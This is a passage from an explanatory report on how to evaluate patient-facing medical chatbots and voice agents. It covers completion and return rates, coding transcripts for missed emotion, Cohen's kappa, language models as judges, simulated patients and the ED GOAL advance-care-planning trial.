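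Those programmes require effort over weeks, so dividing ED GOAL-AI's completion rate by four would be a mistake. A hospital could measure a helper's effect directly by comparing completion rates with and without one. Completion also depends on who can enter the study. Brodeur and colleagues admitted only patients with a laptop or desktop computer to the AMIE study, and acknowledge that technical problems would probably be more common without this rule.

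### Requests for a human, return use and kept appointments

A patient who interrupts a voice agent to ask for a nurse may dislike the agent or have a question only a nurse can answer. Logs should therefore record the reason for each transfer and whether the patient or the software started it. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* describes automated calls to Dutch patients a week after cataract surgery. The software found no clinical concerns in 41.4% of patients, so the other 59% might still need a call from a clinician. These figures measure medical need, not how many patients would have preferred a person. A low number of requests for a person may also be weak evidence that patients accept the agent if it never mentions that a person is available.

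Return use is a harder test than a favourable rating because patients have to make an effort. Tan and colleagues asked people right after their chat how likely they were to use the visit-preparation tool again, which measures intention. To measure return use, they would have had to check whether the same people opened the tool before their next appointment. Even then, some people would not have returned because they had no further appointments.

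Keeping an appointment matters more to a patient's health than finishing a chat. Nearly all of AMIE's patients went on to see a clinician, but they had booked before the chat, so little of that attendance can be attributed to AMIE. Attendance is more informative with a comparison group. *Bidirectional Text Navigation (ColoPrep) Increases Colonoscopy Show Rate* compared two hospitals that introduced two-way text messages with one that didn't. The share of patients who completed their colonoscopy rose by 5.9 percentage points more at the hospitals with the messages. The paper doesn't present ColoPrep as AI, and with only three hospitals, some other local change could have contributed. Still, a result of this kind would be more informative about the AI colonoscopy pilot than the share of patients who completed its calls.

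Patients' behaviour and their ratings can support different conclusions. In Sichuan, patients with access to the chatbot were as likely as the others to attend, buy their medicines and complete their tests. Yet in a survey they were less satisfied with the visit, found communication with the physician less smooth and were less inclined to follow the physician's advice. The survey evidence is weak, because only 13% of patients responded, the response rate was lower in the chatbot group and several of the estimates were imprecise. The dissatisfaction may reflect only who responded, which would make the behavioural records the better guide, or it may be real but undetected in the records of attendance and purchases.

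### Coding a transcript

Transcripts contain mistakes that patients may not notice or mention. To count them consistently, coders need written rules. A simple scheme for a hospital voice agent might have three codes:

| Code | When to mark it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespect | The agent blames or pressures the patient, or ignores a refusal | A patient declines to discuss money, and the agent asks again about the rent |
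| Missed emotion | The patient expresses a feeling, and the next reply doesn't acknowledge it | A patient says she is afraid of dying alone, and the agent asks for her list of medicines |
| Unclear question | The patient asks what a question means, or answers a different one | Asked about his "support system", a man describes his walking frame |

Published coding schemes are usually longer. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, student coders rated replies from physicians and ChatGPT on 13 elements, such as validation of emotion and non-judgmental language. Five or six students coded each reply, and none knew that AI had written some of the replies.

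Some qualities are hard to code even with good rules. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* identified where patients had expressed an emotion that called for a response. The researchers also planned to code how strong each emotion was, but gave up because they couldn't judge this from the text.

Coding transcripts for missed emotion can identify failures that would not show up in a count of the facts collected. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared how a language model and clinicians interviewed the same simulated patients. The model recovered more of the facts in the case descriptions than the clinicians did, but in most runs it changed the subject when the simulated patient disclosed passive suicidal ideation (a wish to be dead without a plan to act on it).

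### Agreement between coders

If two coders apply the rules differently, the counts depend on who did the coding. The simplest check is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but even two people who marked transcripts at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders look for missed emotion in 100 conversations:

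| | Coder B marks it | Coder B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A marks it** | 20 | 5 |
| **Coder A doesn't** | 10 | 65 |

They agree in 85 cases, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. Coder A marks 25% of conversations and coder B marks 30%. By chance, both would mark 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% and neither would mark 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, so *p*ₑ is 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

When a code is rare, kappa can be low even though coders agree in most cases. Suppose coder A finds disrespect in two of the 100 conversations and coder B finds it in three others. They agree in 95 cases, but chance alone would produce agreement in 95.1, so kappa is −0.02. Both figures are needed to show that the coders agree that most conversations were respectful but don't agree on a single example of disrespect.

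Coders can avoid the problem of rare codes by choosing the better of two conversations. For *DischargeSim* (2025), a nurse and a physician did this with simulated conversations about going home from hospital. They agreed 85.7% of the time (kappa 0.715). A language model's choices matched the experts' 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.591). But choosing the better conversation doesn't show whether either is good enough for patients.

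### Language models as coders

Researchers automate coding by putting the rules into a prompt and having a language model score each transcript. For example, the rubric in *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) covers whether a reply acknowledges feelings, accurately reflects the person's experience, stays respectful and non-judgmental, conveys warmth and keeps to safe boundaries.

In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model judge with human raters. They tested two tools that ask emergency patients about their symptoms and estimate how urgent the problem is. One relied entirely on a language model, and the other combined a statistical model with fixed yes-or-no questions. Two critical care clinicians scored both tools on 40 cases based on hospital records, and two postgraduate students scored the parts that concern patients. GPT-5.2 then scored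 the same material.

GPT-5.2's scores had an average correlation of about 0.19 with the clinicians' scores. With the students' scores, the average was 0.09 for one tool and 0.12 for the other. These averages are inflated because Heerschap and colleagues ignored minus signs when calculating them, so a negative correlation counted as agreement. With 40 cases, unrelated scores would produce an average of about 0.13 by this method, so GPT-5.2's agreement with the students was no better than chance.

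The clinicians' scores were often close to the maximum, which left little variation for the judge to match. The judge rated the first tool higher overall, as the clinicians did. For the second tool, its scores correlated with the clinicians' at 0.48 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.44 for whether the tool had asked enough questions, but only 0.01 for fluency. A hospital could reasonably use such a judge to look for missing questions, but not to decide whether patients will find a chatbot pleasant to talk to.

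Clinicians' ratings also could not substitute for lay readers' ratings. On the qualities that both groups scored, their ratings correlated at 0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other. The lay readers were two young, healthy students, so real patients might differ from both groups. A readability formula favoured the second tool, although both clinicians and students found the first one clearer.

Scores from automated judges can also reach a ceiling. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a language model gave the strongest chatbot's conversations almost perfect empathy scores. Its scores correlated at least moderately with those of human raters for most chatbots, but not for that one. A judge like this may help rule out poor chatbots but not distinguish between good ones.

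Automated coding is more useful when the rule is simple and there are many transcripts. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the advice in 1,192 exchanges from Sichuan. The chatbot attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them. Physicians prescribed medicine to a smaller share of patients with access to the chatbot (down 4.6 percentage points from 87%) and ordered tests for a larger share (up 2.7 points from 23%). No patient could have reported this slant after one conversation, because a single warning about antibiotics looks like ordinary caution.

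### A social-needs chatbot with synthetic patients

Researchers often test a chatbot with invented patients to find faults before real patients use it. *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health Chatbot* (2026) describes a chatbot that asks about needs such as housing, food and transport. A social worker with more than 20 years' experience played the patient in 27 scenarios. Three members of the research team, a social worker (apparently the same one), a nurse practitioner and a physician, then judged whether each conversation met each of ten criteria.

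The chatbot met the criterion for clear, respectful and culturally appropriate language in 99% of ratings. The paper calls this figure "agreement", but it matches the average share of favourable ratings, not how often the raters agreed. The published shares imply that the three raters gave 80 favourable ratings out of 81. If so, they disagreed about only one conversation, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, is about −0.01.

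The raters disagreed about safety. The physician thought the chatbot had responded properly to danger in 93% of cases, compared with 59% for the social worker and 56% for the nurse practitioner. Part of the problem was that the chatbot had instructions to stop and alert the care team in an emergency, while the raters expected it to ask more questions first. The researchers changed both the chatbot and the rubric as a result, which is a good use of simulation.

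But a social worker playing a patient risks nothing by answering honestly, unlike the HarborBot patient who feared that an honest answer could affect their care. Someone in a real emergency department may also be in pain, unable to read well, or sitting next to a partner they fear. Real patients can refuse to answer or leave, whereas the social worker finished every conversation. The researchers ran each scenario only once, so they can't tell how often the chatbot would handle the same patient differently.

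Patients simulated by software can be even easier to interview. The simulated patient that talked to the first of Heerschap's tools gave brief, direct answers and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of them. A frightened person with chest pain is unlikely to answer as directly or with as little uncertainty.

When the social-needs chatbot ended one conversation abruptly, the social worker said, "I think the person would have felt abandoned." This is a plausible guess from someone with long experience, but there was no patient to confirm it.

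### The ED GOAL trial

Records can show whether a conversation made any difference after the patient left. The best evidence of this kind concerns ED GOAL, the human-led predecessor of ED GOAL-AI. Its early results were encouraging. In a pilot with 50 seriously ill older patients, 83% found it acceptable, according to *Nurses' Perceptions of Facilitating Advance Care Planning Conversations in the Emergency Department*. *An emergency department nurse led intervention to facilitate serious illness conversations* (Ouchi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a later study of 76 patients, without a comparison group. Patients rated their readiness to talk to their doctor about end-of-life care from 1 ("I have never thought about it") to 5 ("I have already done it"), and the average rose from 2.78 to 3.31 in about a month.

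In the randomised trial *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, Ouchi's group assigned 70 patients to ED GOAL and 71 to usual care, which included information about naming someone to make medical decisions. Research nurses held the ED GOAL conversation by video for about 15 minutes. They also entered the patient's wishes in the medical record, informed the patient's doctors and arranged follow-up appointments where possible.

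| Outcome | Usual care | ED GOAL | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to talk to the doctor, at the start | 2.87 | 2.84 | |
| Readiness after 1 month (main outcome) | 3.32 | 3.37 | 0.58 |
| Clinician documented the patient's wishes within 1 month | 7.0% | 14.3% | 0.18 |
| Within 3 months | 9.9% | 24.3% | 0.03 |
| Within 6 months | 12.7% | 31.4% | 0.008 |

Readiness rose by 0.53 points with ED GOAL, the same as in the 2023 study, but it also rose by 0.45 points with usual care. Most of the earlier improvement would therefore probably have happened without ED GOAL, perhaps because a serious illness and a trip to the emergency department make people think about dying, or because the survey does. Without a comparison group, the 2023 study couldn't have shown this, however many patients it enrolled.

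The trial also found a benefit that the readiness scores did not show. After six months, clinicians had documented the wishes of 22 of the 70 ED GOAL patients, compared with nine of the 71 others, a difference of 19 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval 5 to 32). These counts exclude the researchers' own notes. The researchers suggest that the readiness scores may not have reflected a real change because many patients lowered their answer after the conversation, once they realised they had done less planning than they thought.

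This result is less certain than a success on the main outcome would have been. Documentation was one of several secondary outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one is to differ by chance. Patients' own reports point the same way but are inconclusive. After a month, 17.1% of the ED GOAL group and 7.0% of the usual care group said they had discussed their wishes with their main doctor (*p* = 0.07). Contact from the research team may also have led some doctors to write down more about conversations they would have had anyway. The records couldn't show how good these conversations were.

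None of this shows that ED GOAL-AI would have the same effect. People delivered every part of ED GOAL, and the notes and appointments may have mattered as much as the conversation. A trial could compare ED GOAL-AI, the nurse-led version and usual care, with the same follow-up by the research team in the first two groups. Researchers would also need to recruit broadly, since the ED GOAL trial enrolled only 141 of the 3,227 patients screened.

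### What only the patient can report

Patients' behaviour is evidence of their preferences only if they have a choice. If a hospital made its chatbot the only way to check in, uptake would be close to 100% even if every patient resented it. Attendance would barely change either, because people with chest pain will put up with a chatbot they dislike to see a doctor. Even when patients have a choice, the log may not record their reasons. When a patient cancels through Asa, the London screening chatbot, the log doesn't record whether she would have been embarrassed to explain why to a receptionist.

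A coder can mark where a voice agent ignored a patient's feeling only if the patient expressed it. One patient may calmly answer five questions about dying and then lie awake all night. Another may sound irritated because his back hurts, though he is glad that somebody finally asked. Medical records contain even less about how patients felt, since a note that a clinician "discussed goals of care" reads the same whether the patient felt listened to or cornered.

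Patients are also the only people who can say what they held back, whether they would rather have talked to a person, and whether they felt free to refuse. Even a better call log would not show whether they felt humiliated. Their answers may be too polite, but researchers can correct for some of that by improving how they ask.

The different kinds of evidence work best when researchers use one to decide what to look for in another. If call logs show that many patients hang up when a voice agent asks about money, researchers can read those transcripts for pushy wording and then ask some patients why they left. Ratings matter even when the other results are good. Suppose a voice agent doubled the number of documented conversations about end-of-life care, but a third of its patients said it had pressured them into talking. The hospital would need both figures to decide whether to keep using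 the agent, and it could learn how many patients felt pressured only by asking them.
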